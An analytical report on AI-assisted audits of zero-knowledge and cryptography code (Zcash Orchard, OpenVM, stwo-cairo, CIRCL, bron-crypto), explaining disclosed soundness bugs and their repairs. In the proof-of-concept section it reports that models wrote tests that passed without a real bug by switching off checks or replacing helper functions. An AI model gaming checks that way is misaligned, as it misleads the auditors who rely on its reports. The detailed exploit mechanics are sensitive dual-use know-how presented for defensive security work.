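The argument about the cryptographers is the strongest because it applies to all four years. But the cryptographers would have reported the flaw, while an attacker who found it would have kept quiet. Hornby's skill and the quick repair are relevant mainly to the last few days. Anyone else who started looking when Opus 4.8 came out would have had four or five days before the emergency measures took effect. Wilcox and colleagues also mention that Hornby had AI tools available only to defensive researchers, but don't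 say which.

They advise users not to rely on their assessment or anyone else's. Shielded Labs instead proposed moving all of Orchard's coins through a turnstile into a new pool. This proposal led to the Ironwood pool.

### Four days to a repair

ZODL's engineers Daira-Emma Hopwood, Kris Nuttycombe and Jack Grigg confirmed the flaw within hours. They decided to shut Orchard down before publishing a corrected circuit, because anyone who read the new code could have worked out the flaw and attacked nodes that still ran the old version.

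The shutdown was a soft fork, a change that makes the network's rules stricter. Nodes rejected every transaction that touched Orchard, which stopped any attack without revealing where the error was. The Block's *ZEC rebounds 42% as ZODL founder details two-step emergency upgrade* reports that Josh Swihart, ZODL's founder, gave this reason publicly. Live Bitcoin News' *Zcash emergency upgrade fixes critical bug as ZEC eyes 610 breakout* has the same explanation from the Zcash Foundation, and adds that the network stayed connected during the change because updated nodes did not penalise others still passing on Orchard transactions.

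The repair required a hard fork, NU6.2, which is a change that older software cannot follow. The fork was necessary because a new circuit has a new verification key, and all nodes have to switch to it together.

Accounts of the response give different dates for the same events, mainly because they use different time zones. The advisory uses Mountain Daylight Time (MDT, six hours behind UTC) for most of its timeline, while ZODL uses Eastern Daylight Time (EDT, four hours behind UTC).

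| Event | Time as published | UTC |
|---|---|---|
| Hornby reports the flaw | 29 May, 23:53 MDT | 30 May, 05:53 |
| ZODL acknowledges the report | 30 May, 06:30 MDT | 30 May, 12:30 |
| Planned start of the soft fork | 1 June, 22:00 EDT | 2 June, 02:00 |
| Soft fork takes effect at block 3,363,426 | 1 June, about 21:30 MDT | 2 June, about 03:30 |
| NU6.2 reopens Orchard at block 3,364,600 | 3 June, 00:05 EDT | 3 June, 04:05 |

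ZODL began contacting miners and exchanges privately on the evening of 31 May. The engineers supplied updated software the next evening, but the first attempt at the soft fork failed because of coordination problems. They quickly wrote a second patch, which took effect about two hours later than planned according to ZODL, or an hour and a half according to the advisory's timeline. The network was unstable for a few hours while miners moved to the new rules.

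Orchard stayed closed for about 24 hours, while transparent transactions and the older Sapling pool kept working. After NU6.2, some users reported on Zcash's forum that their wallets still could not send coins, because the wallets' developers had received almost no notice.

The soft fork came about 70 hours after Hornby's report and the full repair about 94 hours after it. ZODL could not impose either change, so both depended on miners and other operators choosing to install the software. Aztec's old contract could not be repaired this way because nobody could change it.

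### Price and cost

Shielded Labs published its account on 4 June, after the repair was complete, and ZEC's price then fell sharply. The Block's *Security researcher finds Zcash vulnerability allowing 'unlimited' counterfeit minting; ZEC drops 31%* put the initial fall at 31%. BlockSec reports a fall of more than 40% and over $100 million in liquidations (forced sales of positions financed with borrowed money). The article on Cryptocurrency & Blockchain News reports a fall of roughly 60% and a loss of more than $4 billion in market value. The figures probably cover different periods.

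The Block later reported that the price had rebounded by 42%. After a 40% fall, a 42% rise leaves the price about 15% below where it started. These figures reflect what traders thought of a currency whose supply nobody could fully verify, and perhaps also the prospect that AI would find more bugs, but they don't measure theft.

Reports that the discovery cost $200 warrant caution because Shielded Labs' disclosure, ZODL's account and the advisory give no cost. If the $200 refers to charges for using the model, it leaves out Hornby's fee and the time he spent building the harness, which probably cost far more.

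### The audit that finished a day too early

On the day Hornby found the flaw, the security firm Least Authority finished another AI-assisted audit of Zcash. The audit took seven weeks and was requested by Zcash Community Grants, a funding programme. The firm's agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT 5.4. The firm notes that it could not use Opus 4.8 because Anthropic released that model one day before the final reports were delivered.

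The audit covered five repositories, including halo2 and orchard, which contain the code for the Orchard circuit. The faulty multiplication was in halo2, and Least Authority lists the proof system's soundness among the areas it paid particular attention to. The flaw was therefore within the audit's scope, though an agent may never have examined the relevant lines closely.

Least Authority's agents started with a broad search, in which each had to find one concrete problem, backed by evidence, that was not already in a shared table of leads. In a second strategy, the auditors gave the agents a threat model (a description of likely attacks) based on the project's documentation and past vulnerabilities. In a third, they directed the agents to specific attack scenarios and selected parts of the code. The auditors then removed duplicates, tried to confirm each remaining lead with tests or a proof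 of concept, and reviewed the results by hand.

| Repository | High | Medium | Low | Informational | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zebra | 5 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 17 |
| orchard | 0 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| zcash | 0 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| librustzcash | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| halo2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 17 | 12 | 12 | 47 |

About half of the 47 confirmed issues were low-severity or informational. Five of the six high-severity ones were in zebra, a program for running a Zcash node. Zcash's developers already knew of two findings from the interim reports and were working on them. Least Authority rejected a "significant amount" of duplicates and false positives but gives no number, so the share of correct leads is unknown.

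The firm's summary does not describe the high-severity issue in halo2, and the firm does not claim to have found the Orchard flaw. ZODL and the advisory credit Hornby alone with finding the Orchard flaw.

The comparison does not show that the newer model made the difference, because the two projects also differed in their harnesses, their auditors and the amount of code they had to cover. Least Authority spent only two to three weeks collecting leads and the last three weeks of the project sorting them and writing reports, so its search had ended around 8 May, almost three weeks before Opus 4.8 came out. Least Authority suggests that future audits should concentrate on the most security-critical components, which is close to what Hornby did.

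### Model, harness and expert

Only some of the primary documents give AI a specific role. Shielded Labs' disclosure, which Hornby co-wrote, names Opus 4.8 and credits it with helping to write the exploit. ZODL's account mentions only that the discovery followed the release of new AI tools. The OSV advisory credits Hornby with finding the flaw during an audit and does not mention AI. The evidence for the model's importance therefore comes largely from Hornby and his employer, although they have no obvious reason to understate his own part.

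Hornby's history with Zcash is evidence that the model contributed substantially. He had known the project since before Orchard opened and had been searching with AI tools since April, but he found the flaw one day after gaining access to Opus 4.8. BlockSec says earlier audits of the same circuit with older models had missed it, but does not identify those audits or say how thorough they were.

Hornby may have changed both the model and the target at once, so the timing is not conclusive evidence that the newer model made the difference. The disclosure mentions the targeted review of the Orchard circuit only in connection with Opus 4.8. If he had not aimed the earlier models at that circuit with the same effort, the narrower target could account for some of the success. Choosing the target was Hornby's contribution as the expert, and it was a good choice because most of the bugs in the survey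 by Chaliasos and colleagues were in circuits.

QuillAudits' *Zcash Orchard Bug and Formal Verification* (2026) has the only figure that bears directly on how much the narrow target helped. It reports that the same model missed the bug three times out of four in broader runs, but gives no source. If the figure comes from just four runs, the true success rate in such runs could be anywhere from about 1% to 80%, so it is weak evidence of the narrow target's effect.

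Taken at face value, though, a success rate of one in four would be useful to an auditor. Four independent runs would have a 68% chance of finding the bug at least once, and ten runs would have a 94% chance. The auditor would still have to recognise the correct finding among the false ones, and neither Shielded Labs' disclosure nor the CryptoPotato article gives the number of false alarms Hornby had to discard. The proof of concept matters here because it lets the auditor test a finding rather than judge whether the model is right.

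Earlier experts and earlier models had both failed to find the flaw, but that does not establish BlockSec's broader conclusion that neither the expert nor the model would have been enough alone. Nobody has published a run of Opus 4.8 in a simple harness directed by someone with no knowledge of Zcash, or a comparison that changes only the model and keeps Hornby's harness, prompts and target the same. Both tests would be easy to run on the old code, provided that the models had not learned about the flaw from the published accounts.

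### Later reviews

After the repair, Anthropic audited Zcash with another of its models, Mythos, at the request of Shielded Labs. Zooko Wilcox announced on 12 June that the audit "did not find any more serious bugs in the Zcash protocol", as quoted in Bitcoinist's *Zcash Founder Says Anthropic AI Audit Found No Serious Protocol Bugs*. According to Yellow's *Zcash Gets Rare Relief As Mythos Finds No New Protocol Flaws*, Shielded Labs wrote the prompts and promised to publish more detail.

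Wilcox's short statement does not rule out minor findings, and it does not give the number of runs or the parts of the code they covered, so it is hard to say how reassuring the result is. If Mythos had the success rate that QuillAudits reports for Opus 4.8 in broad searches, a single run would miss a given bug of this kind three times out of four. Mythos may well be better than that, but the audit could not test whether it would have found the original error, because the code had been repaired and the flaw was already public.

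zkSecurity also audited Orchard after the repair. In zkSecurity's *Audit of Zcash*, the manual review found no issue that affected the security of the deployed protocol, and a separate computer-checked formalisation gave the auditors high confidence in the circuit's soundness. They did find places where the circuit's components were easy to misuse, so that a later change could break soundness without anyone noticing. The firm's AI scanner, zkao, had flagged two of these, one in a hash function and the other in a different kind of elliptic-curve multiplication.

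## OpenVM and Starknet: AI auditors on virtual machines that prove their work

zkao, the scanner that flagged those two weak spots in Orchard's components, had already found a critical soundness bug in a library for OpenVM, an open-source zkVM. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, described the find on 17 July for zkSecurity, which sells zkao. (Stefanos Chaliasos also led the survey of 141 vulnerabilities.) Ten days later Sun (2026), in *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet’s zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor*, announced a soundness bug in stwo-cairo, the proof system of the Starknet blockchain. Yi Sun is a co-founder of Axiom, which develops OpenVM and presents its auditor to customers as part of OpenVM's security. Both firms therefore benefit commercially when their auditors look capable.

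### The pairing check in OpenVM

OpenVM supplies libraries for guest programs, which are the programs that run inside a zkVM. One of these libraries, openvm-pairing, checks equations that involve pairings. A pairing takes a point from each of two elliptic-curve groups and returns an element of a much larger field, with p¹² elements for some prime p. The verifiers of several popular SNARKs multiply a few pairings and accept the proof if the product is 1. BLS signatures, which many blockchains use, rely on the same test.

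The computation starts with the Miller loop, which produces a value f. Many values of f represent the same pairing, so a second step, the final exponentiation, removes this ambiguity by raising f to the power h = (p¹² − 1)/r, where r is the size of the groups. The equation holds if f^h = 1.

The final exponentiation takes too much computation to do inside a circuit. For the curve BN254, h has about 2,790 binary digits. OpenVM therefore uses a shortcut from a paper by Novakovic and Eagen, in which the prover does the hard part outside the circuit and supplies a value that is easy to check.

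For example, in a field of 13 elements with r = 3, the exponent h is 12/3 = 4. The elements whose fourth power is 1 are 1, 5, 8 and 12, which are also the only non-zero cubes. To show that 5⁴ = 1, the prover can supply 7, and the verifier checks that 7³ = 343, which equals 5 modulo 13.

In the real version, the prover supplies a value c and a scaling factor u, and the program checks that f·u = c^λ. Here λ is a multiple of r that makes c^λ fast to compute. The prover needs u because without it, some valid values of f have no suitable c.

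The shortcut is sound only if u cannot affect the result of the final exponentiation. For BN254 and BLS12-381, the two curves in the library, it is enough for u to belong to a smaller field of p⁶ elements inside the large one, because the final exponentiation turns every non-zero element of the smaller field into 1. OpenVM stores an element of the large field as six coefficients, so testing whether u is in the smaller field takes three comparisons, to check that the second, fourth and sixth coefficients are zero.

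OpenVM's code left out these three comparisons. It rejected c = 0 but accepted any u, so a dishonest prover could satisfy the equation even when the pairing statement was false. The library also had a slower routine that performed the full exponentiation, but the program ran it only when the fast check failed. As in the division circuit, the prover computed a value elsewhere and the code omitted one of the conditions on it. Version 1.6.0 added the missing comparisons.

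The proving system itself worked as intended, but the library's pairing check could return "true" for a false equation. OpenVM would then have correctly proved that the guest program had run and that the check had returned "true". Only guest programs that used the library were at risk, and they could have accepted forged SNARK proofs or signatures. Ethereum has a built-in pairing function, and a system that reproduced it with this library could have proved the wrong outcome for an Ethereum transaction. Chaliasos and Pham do not name any affected project. They believe that all of OpenVM's partners have upgraded.

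OpenVM had already been through a good deal of review. Axiom's *Security considerations for OpenVM* lists external audits on Cantina's platform and an internal audit. By February 2026, Nethermind Research had also formally verified OpenVM's basic RISC-V instructions, but not the pairing library.

### Two generations of models and a nine-hour scan

The discovery came out of a series of experiments on open-source cryptography. zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 1* describes two set-ups: a language model with a simple prompt, and a model with "skills", instructions that the firm's experts write and maintain. The firm normally ran zkao only on important projects where these simpler set-ups had already found real bugs, as they had in Cloudflare's CIRCL library. They found none in OpenVM, but zkSecurity ran zkao on it anyway.

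| Scan of OpenVM | Models' ratings | Result of human triage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3, with a simple prompt and then with skills (about March 2026) | Several findings Critical or High | Valid observations, but none exploitable |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex 5.4, as soon as they came out | Several findings Critical or High | Valid observations, but none exploitable |
| zkao, more than nine and a half hours | Pairing bug Critical | Pairing bug confirmed, other findings not examined in depth |

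The newer models did no better on OpenVM than the older ones. Both generations described real features of the code but greatly overstated their importance, and zkSecurity's staff downgraded every finding to "informative".

Chaliasos and Pham think the simpler set-ups failed because a zkVM is too interconnected. In an ordinary cryptography library, the main agent can give each helper agent one folder, which often contains a single algorithm, and collect the bugs they report. In a zkVM, two modules that are secure on their own can be insecure together, so a helper has to report what its module assumes and what it leaves to other modules. A report that is too short omits the detail that causes the bug, and one that is too long fills the main agent's context window (the text a model can handle at once), even if the window holds a million tokens.

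Chaliasos and Pham say the discovery confirmed their hypothesis, but the bug is not a very good example of it. The missing test belonged in a short routine that appears once for each curve, and the condition on u comes from Theorem 3 of the paper that the routine implements. A reviewer who compared the routine with the paper could have found the error without understanding the rest of OpenVM. zkao found it with a procedure called "cryptopsy", which alternates between the code and the academic literature on known attacks and pitfalls. That comparison may have helped more than any ability to combine knowledge of many modules.

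The experiment also changed several things at once. Chaliasos and Pham do not name the models behind zkao's successful scan, and they give no running times for the simpler scans. zkao may have succeeded because it had a better model, better instructions or more time.

### How zkao works

Chance may also have played a part. zkSecurity's launch announcement, *zkao* (February 2026), calls a single scan "a coin flip". It cites an experiment by security researcher Sean Heelan in which OpenAI's o3 found a known flaw in Linux code in only 8 of 100 runs.

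Bad luck could also explain the failed scans of OpenVM. Two models from each of two generations, each with two set-ups, make eight combinations. If zkSecurity ran each combination once and each had an 8% chance of finding the pairing bug, there was about a 50% chance that all eight would miss it. The real chance of finding it is unknown, but eight failures would not show that the models could not find the bug.

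zkao's design follows from this view of scanning. It connects to a project's code and scans it repeatedly, both on a schedule and whenever zkSecurity adopts a better model or adds a new pattern of vulnerability from its audits. It merges duplicate findings and produces reports with line numbers, severity ratings and suggested repairs. The tool grew out of SnarkSentinel, an experimental auditor that the firm described in zkSecurity's *Bug Hunt*. At launch it covered only circuits in Circom.

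Human auditors supply much of zkao's knowledge. When zkSecurity audited Aleo, a blockchain for private applications, and its programming language Leo, it first ran zkao with the latest model. Staff checked the tool's findings while reviewing the code independently, then used new instructions, tests or tools to teach it to find the bugs they had found themselves. They repeated this cycle several times. A project's developers can also teach zkao by marking findings as right or wrong, which Chaliasos and Pham say reduces false positives in later scans.

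zkSecurity's *AI Bug Detection for Cryptography Code*, the product page, promises that "every finding is worth your time". The OpenVM scan cannot confirm this. It returned many findings, and the staff had time only for a quick pass, in which the pairing bug stood out. Nobody has published how many of the others were false.

### A check that disappeared from stwo-cairo

Starknet is a rollup, a blockchain that processes transactions itself and uses proofs to show Ethereum that it followed the rules. According to Sun, it held about $400 million of users' assets in early July 2026. Its proofs come from stwo-cairo, StarkWare's system for proving that programs ran correctly on a virtual machine called the Cairo VM.

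stwo-cairo records a program's execution in many separate tables, including one for memory and others for particular instructions. The verifier has to know that the tables agree, so that a value an instruction claims to have read is the value in memory. It uses a technique called LogUp, which turns each entry into a fraction. Suppose a program reads the values 5, 5 and 8. The reads contribute

1/(X − 5) + 1/(X − 5) + 1/(X − 8),

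and the memory table, which lists 5 as read twice and 8 as read once, contributes

−2/(X − 5) − 1/(X − 8).

The total is zero for every X. If the prover changes the last read to 9, the total becomes 1/(X − 9) − 1/(X − 8), which is never zero. The verifier tests the total at a random X, so an inconsistent record almost never passes when the field is large.

To save the verifier from adding up the fractions, the prover supplies a sum for each table, and the verifier checks that these sums add up to zero. Other checks must ensure that each sum matches its table's contents. Axiom's auditor found that they did not ensure this for one of the memory sums, because the verifier counted it in the total but left it out of the hash that generates the random challenges. A dishonest prover could therefore choose that sum freely and hide an inconsistency elsewhere. The flaw was in both the Rust version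 of the verifier and the Cairo version, which allows one proof to verify another.

In March OtterSec had already described similar errors in six other systems, which left values out of their hashes. zkSecurity's *Audit of the Stwo-Cairo Verifier* (2025), a three-week human review for StarkWare, had found two high-severity problems with the same total. The code left identifiers of memory entries out of the hash, and it accepted sums for tables that the proof did not use. The auditors noted that only one optional part of the system, a group of memory tables, avoided the second problem, because there the code checked that the number of sums matched the number of tables.

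Sun traces the 2026 bug to a later refactor, a reorganisation of code that is not supposed to change its behaviour. The refactor simplified how the verifier handled the sums and dropped the check that zkSecurity had relied on.

Sun dates the refactor to June 2026 and Axiom's report to StarkWare to 5 June. If both dates are right, the auditor found the bug within five days, while the Orchard flaw had lasted four years. Sun writes that StarkWare deployed a fix to the live network shortly after the report, which suggests that the new code was already in use on Starknet, but does not say when it went live.

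Axiom's original announcement said that the bug had existed since StarkWare published the code and that zkSecurity's audit had missed it. After zkSecurity objected, Axiom examined the July 2025 version, found that the sum had been properly tied to its table, and corrected the announcement in August. Sun does not explain whether the mistake came from the AI auditor or from Axiom's staff. The bug was real, but the mistaken claim that a human audit had missed it would have made the AI look more impressive.

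### Autonomy and the value of a proof of concept

Axiom reports the more autonomous search. Its auditor uses several agents to propose vulnerabilities, discard false positives and try to confirm the rest by exploiting them in a test. According to Sun, the auditor was given a general prompt to investigate stwo-cairo, with no hint about which component to examine, and ran without human help. Hornby, by contrast, had directed his search at one circuit and given the model a few hints.

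Axiom's staff had still chosen the target and prepared the agents for it. Each agent could consult a private database of security problems from Axiom's internal reviews of OpenVM. The database includes the auditor's earlier false positives as well as real bugs, which Sun considers essential to avoid many incorrect reports. The agents may therefore have had examples of similar errors, although Sun does not list its contents. The announcement also omits the models, the cost, the running time and the number of other findings, so an outsider cannot tell whether the auditor found the bug on its first attempt or after many failures.

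People played a larger part in the OpenVM case. zkao produced a detailed report and a small proof of concept on its own, but zkSecurity's staff had to pick the finding out of the results. They then confirmed that it was exploitable, worked out which projects it might affect and handled the disclosure. A very quick check was enough to justify contacting OpenVM's developers.

zkSecurity had also tried to automate this triage. Its idea was to have a model turn each of its own reports into a working proof of concept and to treat the bug as real if the test succeeded. But Chaliasos and Pham found that models were very good at writing tests that succeeded even when the bug did not exist. Some of these tests replaced helper functions, switched off checks or simulated parts of the system in an unrealistic way. Examining them took longer than examining the original reports.

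A proof of concept is therefore convincing only if an attacker could make the same changes. An attacker controls the prover, so a test may use a dishonest prover but must not change the verifier. Axiom's test met this standard, according to Sun. The auditor modified the prover to produce a proof of a program with a wrong multiplication result, and the unmodified verifiers accepted it.

The two firms differ most in what they report about failures. zkSecurity describes two rounds of useless findings, misleading tests and a backlog that its staff could not work through. Sun mentions false positives only as a problem that the database helps control. Sun's auditor may be better, but the difference may also be because Sun's account is shorter and more promotional.

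### What others have confirmed

For the OpenVM bug, public records confirm the flaw and the repair. They do not confirm zkSecurity's account of how the search went.

| Claim | Support from outside the firm that made it |
|---|---|
| OpenVM's pairing library lacked a necessary check | OpenVM's advisory, the public vulnerability record and the published fix |
| zkao found the flaw | No independent record |
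| Earlier models failed to find it | None |
| stwo-cairo's verifier had a soundness bug in June 2026 | StarkWare's code is public, but StarkWare appears to have published no statement |
| Axiom's auditor worked autonomously from a general prompt | None |
| StarkWare repaired the bug and paid a bounty | None |

GitHub reserved the identifier CVE-2026-46669 for the OpenVM flaw on 15 May 2026, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-46669* (2026). Axiom was already recommending version 1.6.0 that month. The record became public on 10 June, five weeks before zkSecurity's article. MITRE's *CVE-2026-46669* (2026) lists the method of discovery as unknown and includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that a proof of concept exists.

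zkSecurity reports that OpenVM's maintainers agreed with zkao's rating of Critical. NVD's *CVE-2026-46669 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, shows a slightly lower score from GitHub, 8.7 out of 10, which counts as High. The score assumes serious harm to the integrity of the library's results, but none to other systems. For a library this may understate the danger, because other systems act on those results.

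zkSecurity's *Audit of OpenVM 2.0* (2026) describes a paid review for Axiom, which develops OpenVM. The review began on 27 March, at about the same time as the AI experiments. Chaliasos and Pham thank Sun for comments on their article but do not mention the audit. The audit's scope included both files with the missing check, but the auditors reviewed only the changes made to the pairing library since version 1.5.0.

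Axiom was also using its own AI scanner on OpenVM by the summer. *Releasing OpenVM 2.0 to Production* (Sun, 2026) credits the scanner with finding real vulnerabilities before the external audit, but does not describe them or say when the scans began. It is unclear whether the scanner had examined the pairing library before zkao found the bug. If it had, it missed a critical flaw in Axiom's own software.

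Starknet's permissioned design limited the danger from the stwo-cairo bug. Only an authorised prover can submit proofs, so an outsider would have had to take control of it to exploit the bug. Sun's conclusion that no user assets were at risk goes a little too far. While the faulty verifier was in use, users had to trust whoever ran the prover, which is the trust that a rollup's proofs are meant to make unnecessary.

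## Cloudflare's CIRCL: seven confirmed bugs and the work of sorting them

The OpenVM scan was part of a larger experiment in which zkSecurity ran language models on more than 200 open-source cryptography projects. One of them was CIRCL, a library from the internet company Cloudflare. CIRCL contains advanced and post-quantum cryptography (methods meant to withstand quantum computers) for experimental deployment, but the package index ecosyste.ms lists 6,861 packages that depend on it. Cloudflare gave each CIRCL bug its own severity rating, so outsiders can compare the models' judgement with a maintainer's.

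### The scan and its results

zkSecurity first scanned CIRCL with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. The six bugs from this stage all came from runs that included the experts' "skills". zkao then scanned the same library and found a seventh. Staff checked each bug, tested whether an attacker could exploit it and reported it to Cloudflare, which fixed all seven and paid bounties for most of them.

| Part of CIRCL | Error | AI rating | Cloudflare's rating | Found by |
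|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold RSA | Lost precision when creating key shares | Critical | Low | Opus 4.6 |
| Equality proof | Prover chose the length of the challenge | High | Low | Opus 4.6 |
| BLS signatures | No check that messages differ | Medium | High | Opus 4.6 |
| Equality proof | Hash ignored minus signs | High | Low | Opus 4.6 |
| HPKE encryption | Missing key not rejected | Medium | Medium (duplicate) | GPT-5.3 |
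| Threshold RSA | Overflow and rounding when combining signatures | High | Medium | Opus 4.6 |
| Attribute-based encryption | One condition enough where the policy required two | Critical | Critical | zkao |

With the same instructions, GPT-5.3 mostly confirmed what Opus 4.6 had found. A few weeks later, zkSecurity repeated the scan with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and the roles reversed. The firm sees this as a reason not to tie conclusions to particular models. The reversal could also be partly chance, since zkSecurity does not say how many times it ran each pair of models.

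zkSecurity says the current version of zkao consistently finds all seven bugs. This is weak evidence of how zkao would do on unfamiliar code, because the firm uses these experiments to build the benchmark on which it improves the tool.

### A proof that set its own standard

Two of the bugs broke the soundness of the same proof, which concerns discrete logarithms. If gˣ = a modulo a large number N, then x is the discrete logarithm of a to the base g. Computing a from x is easy, but finding x from a should be infeasible. The proof shows, without revealing x, that the same secret x satisfies both gˣ = a and hˣ = b. In threshold signing, where several people hold shares of one key, a participant can use such a proof to show that they signed with their real share.

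In its usual form, the proof has three steps:

1. The prover picks a random number r and commits to gʳ and hʳ.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge c.
3. The prover answers with z = r + c·x, and the verifier checks that g^z = gʳ·aᶜ and h^z = hʳ·bᶜ.

If the two pairs have different secrets, then whatever the prover commits to, at most one challenge has an answer that passes both checks. A cheating prover has to guess that challenge in advance. With a k-bit challenge, the guess succeeds with probability 1/2ᵏ, which is negligible for k = 128.

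CIRCL's version derives the challenge from a hash (the Fiat–Shamir method), and a security parameter sets the challenge's length in bits. The verifier read this parameter from the proof itself, so the prover could choose how strict the check would be. Half of all guesses would succeed against a one-bit challenge, and an eight-bit one would take about 256 attempts, which the prover could make in private. Honest provers used a proper length, so their proofs did not reveal the problem.

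The verifier, or a protocol both sides have agreed on, must fix every parameter that determines how strict the check is. Adding the challenge length to the hash would not have been enough, because a prover could still choose a short challenge and hash its length correctly. Cloudflare removed the length from the proof and made the verifying program supply it. An application that copied the length from the incoming message would bring the flaw back.

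The second soundness bug was harder to see. The verifier did not check that the numbers in a statement lay between 0 and N, and its hash ignored minus signs. Raising a number to an even power also removes any minus sign, so when the challenge was even, about half the time, an honest proof was also valid for a false statement with one sign reversed. A reviewer had to consider the hash and the algebra together to find the bug, because ignoring signs is harmless if every number is positive, and the algebra is correct. zkSecurity calls this the most interesting bug of the seven and says that models have surprised its staff most with this kind of reasoning. Cloudflare added the missing range check.

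### Arithmetic slips and missing refusals

The threshold RSA bugs were mistakes in ordinary arithmetic. To split a key, the code gives each player the value of a secret polynomial at that player's number. It calculated the powers of that number in floating point, which has 53 significant bits and cannot distinguish 2⁵³ from 2⁵³ + 1. With 100 players and a threshold of 27, the calculation needs 100²⁶, or 10⁵², so rounding would give some players wrong shares.

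When players combined their signatures, the code divided too early and dropped the fraction. If players 1, 3 and 5 of a group of five sign together, one coefficient should be 120 × 15/8 = 225. The code rounded 15/8 down to 1 and got 120. With about 21 players, the numbers could also overflow their 64-bit integers. Opus 4.6 reported the rounding and the overflow as one finding, although either alone can make a signature invalid. zkSecurity has often seen models group true observations this way without working out how they relate.

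Developers could have caught both threshold RSA bugs by running the code honestly with suitable numbers. The bugs in the other components appear only when developers test something that should fail.

HPKE, a standard for public-key encryption, has a mode in which both parties must already share a secret key. CIRCL was supposed to check for the key and refuse to start the mode without it. A mistaken use of Go's "or" operator merged two modes into one label, so the check never ran for one of them. Someone else had already reported this bug to Cloudflare.

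Attribute-based encryption lets a sender specify who can read a message, such as anyone who "works in finance and is in the USA". For an "and" condition, the code should split a secret into two random-looking parts that are useless separately, so a secret of 10 might become 7 and 3. CIRCL generated a random part but then overwrote it, which left 10 and 0, so one part was the whole secret. The parts still added up correctly, so authorised readers saw no sign of the bug.

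The bug was severe because CIRCL wraps every policy in an extra "and", and every user's key satisfies one side of it. That side received the whole secret, so anyone with any key could read any message. zkao rated the bug correctly. zkSecurity says many models would have dismissed it as untidy code, but it publishes no comparison. Cloudflare's one-line fix changes how the code splits new secrets, so anyone with a key and a copy of a message encrypted before the fix can still read it.

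### Why the severity ratings differed

The AI rated four of the CIRCL bugs more severe than Cloudflare did, one less severe and two the same. The one it rated less severe was in the code for BLS signatures, which let a verifier check many signatures at once. In the mode CIRCL offered, checking them together is safe only if all the messages differ, and the code did not check for this. An attacker could have registered a key derived from a victim's key and made it appear that the victim had signed.

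The model named both the missing check and the attack, but rated the bug's severity as medium. In its reasoning, it treated the documentation, which leaves the check to the calling program, as a safeguard. zkSecurity's staff reported the bug as critical, and Cloudflare settled on high.

Some of the model's overrating is less clearly a mistake. Cloudflare rated bugs under its bounty programme, which considers whether they affect its own live services. It therefore gave a low rating to the bug that let the prover choose the challenge length, although it completely broke the proof's soundness. For another company that relied on the proof, the model's "high" rating could be more accurate. Neither rating can account for how every project that depends on CIRCL uses it, and many may never call the affected functions.

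Reports about CIRCL were already difficult to sort when people wrote them. Botanica Software's *CVE-2025-8556* (2025) describes several flaws the firm found in CIRCL's code for the elliptic curve FourQ. The staff who screen reports for Cloudflare's bounty programme gave a "lukewarm" reply, and Cloudflare acknowledged the flaws only after the firm contacted it directly. OSV's *GHSA 2x5j vhc8 9cwm* rates their severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10.

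### Bron Labs' library

*AI meets Cryptography 3* (Chaliasos, Pham and False Witness Team, 2026) covers bron-crypto, a Bron Labs library for threshold signatures and other calculations in which several parties cooperate without revealing their secrets. Opus 4.6 searched for bugs while Codex 5.3 checked its findings, and then they swapped roles. The scans produced 30 findings, and zkSecurity's staff validated four of them.

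| Bug in bron-crypto | AI rating | Bron's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Two swapped values corrupt stored key shares | Critical | High |
| Hash function forgets earlier input | High | Low |
| Curve check accepts invalid points and rejects valid ones | High | Medium |
| Test for zero actually tests for one | Low | Low |

The ratings follow the pattern from CIRCL. Across both libraries, the AI overrated seven of eleven bugs and underrated one. The most serious Bron bug could have stopped a wallet's owners from signing, and so from moving their money, but it did not reveal the key. The hash and curve bugs were in adapters for Go's standard interfaces, which Bron's own protocols do not use.

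The article calls all four "essentially 'typo' bugs" that older models can detect. Developers could also have detected them, because a test with honest inputs would fail in each case. A curve check that rejects every valid point can survive only in code that hardly anyone runs. The results are therefore evidence that models are good at reading neglected code, but they are little evidence about whether models can find a missing constraint in a working proof system, which is harder.

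According to the article, Bron's developers fixed the other 26 findings before zkSecurity had time to check them, so they are not necessarily false alarms. A single update called "Robustness fixes" resolved several of zkSecurity's findings, which led the firm to suspect that Bron had run its own model and got an overlapping list.

### Repeated runs and duplicates

Chaliasos and colleagues conclude from the Bron scans and similar ones that repeated runs of one model with similar prompts converge on roughly the same bugs. They link this to the growing number of duplicate reports in bounty programmes, where different people run the same models on the same code. They argue that after a few runs, only a better harness will find more bugs. In February, zkSecurity had advertised zkao partly by claiming that "probability compounds with repeated runs".

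Both claims can be true if some bugs are much easier to find than others. Suppose a library has ten easy bugs, each with a 95% chance of being found in a run, and ten hard ones, each with a 5% chance. On average, one run finds about ten bugs and three runs find about eleven distinct bugs, so the auditor might reasonably stop there. Thirty runs would find about eighteen. The article does not give the number of runs compared or how much their findings overlapped, and the firm has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells a harness. The firm says it is studying how many runs are enough.

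A separate scan of CIRCL found a flaw that these results leave out. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7R9KHDAS · cloudflare/circl* describes the flaw, which Claude found in the BLS code and Anthropic reported on 16 April 2026. In one of the library's two configurations, the verifier did not reject the identity point (the curve's equivalent of zero) as a signature, so one fixed value passed as anyone's signature on any message.

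This flaw was worse than the BLS bug zkSecurity had reported, and it remained after Cloudflare fixed that bug. It isn't among zkSecurity's seven. The firm's models may have missed it, or it may have been among the unchecked candidates. In *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* (2026), Chaliasos later acknowledged that zkSecurity's AI auditors had missed some bugs that the firm found afterwards, but he didn't say how many.

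The person who reported the bug to Cloudflare for Anthropic said he did not understand some of the mathematics. He vouched for the bug because a short, easily understood program showed the library accepting the false signature. He also offered to send Cloudflare four less severe findings from the same scan, either unchecked right away or later, after validation. Cloudflare released a patch on 21 June.

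### The cost of checking

zkSecurity says only that it had "many" candidate findings for CIRCL. Across all 200-odd projects it had more than a thousand, and it calls sorting them the biggest bottleneck, because an expert checks every report before it goes to a project. The firm gives no figures for hours or false alarms, so readers can't calculate what the seven bugs cost to find or what share of the candidates were real. Least Authority's report on Zcash had a similar gap.

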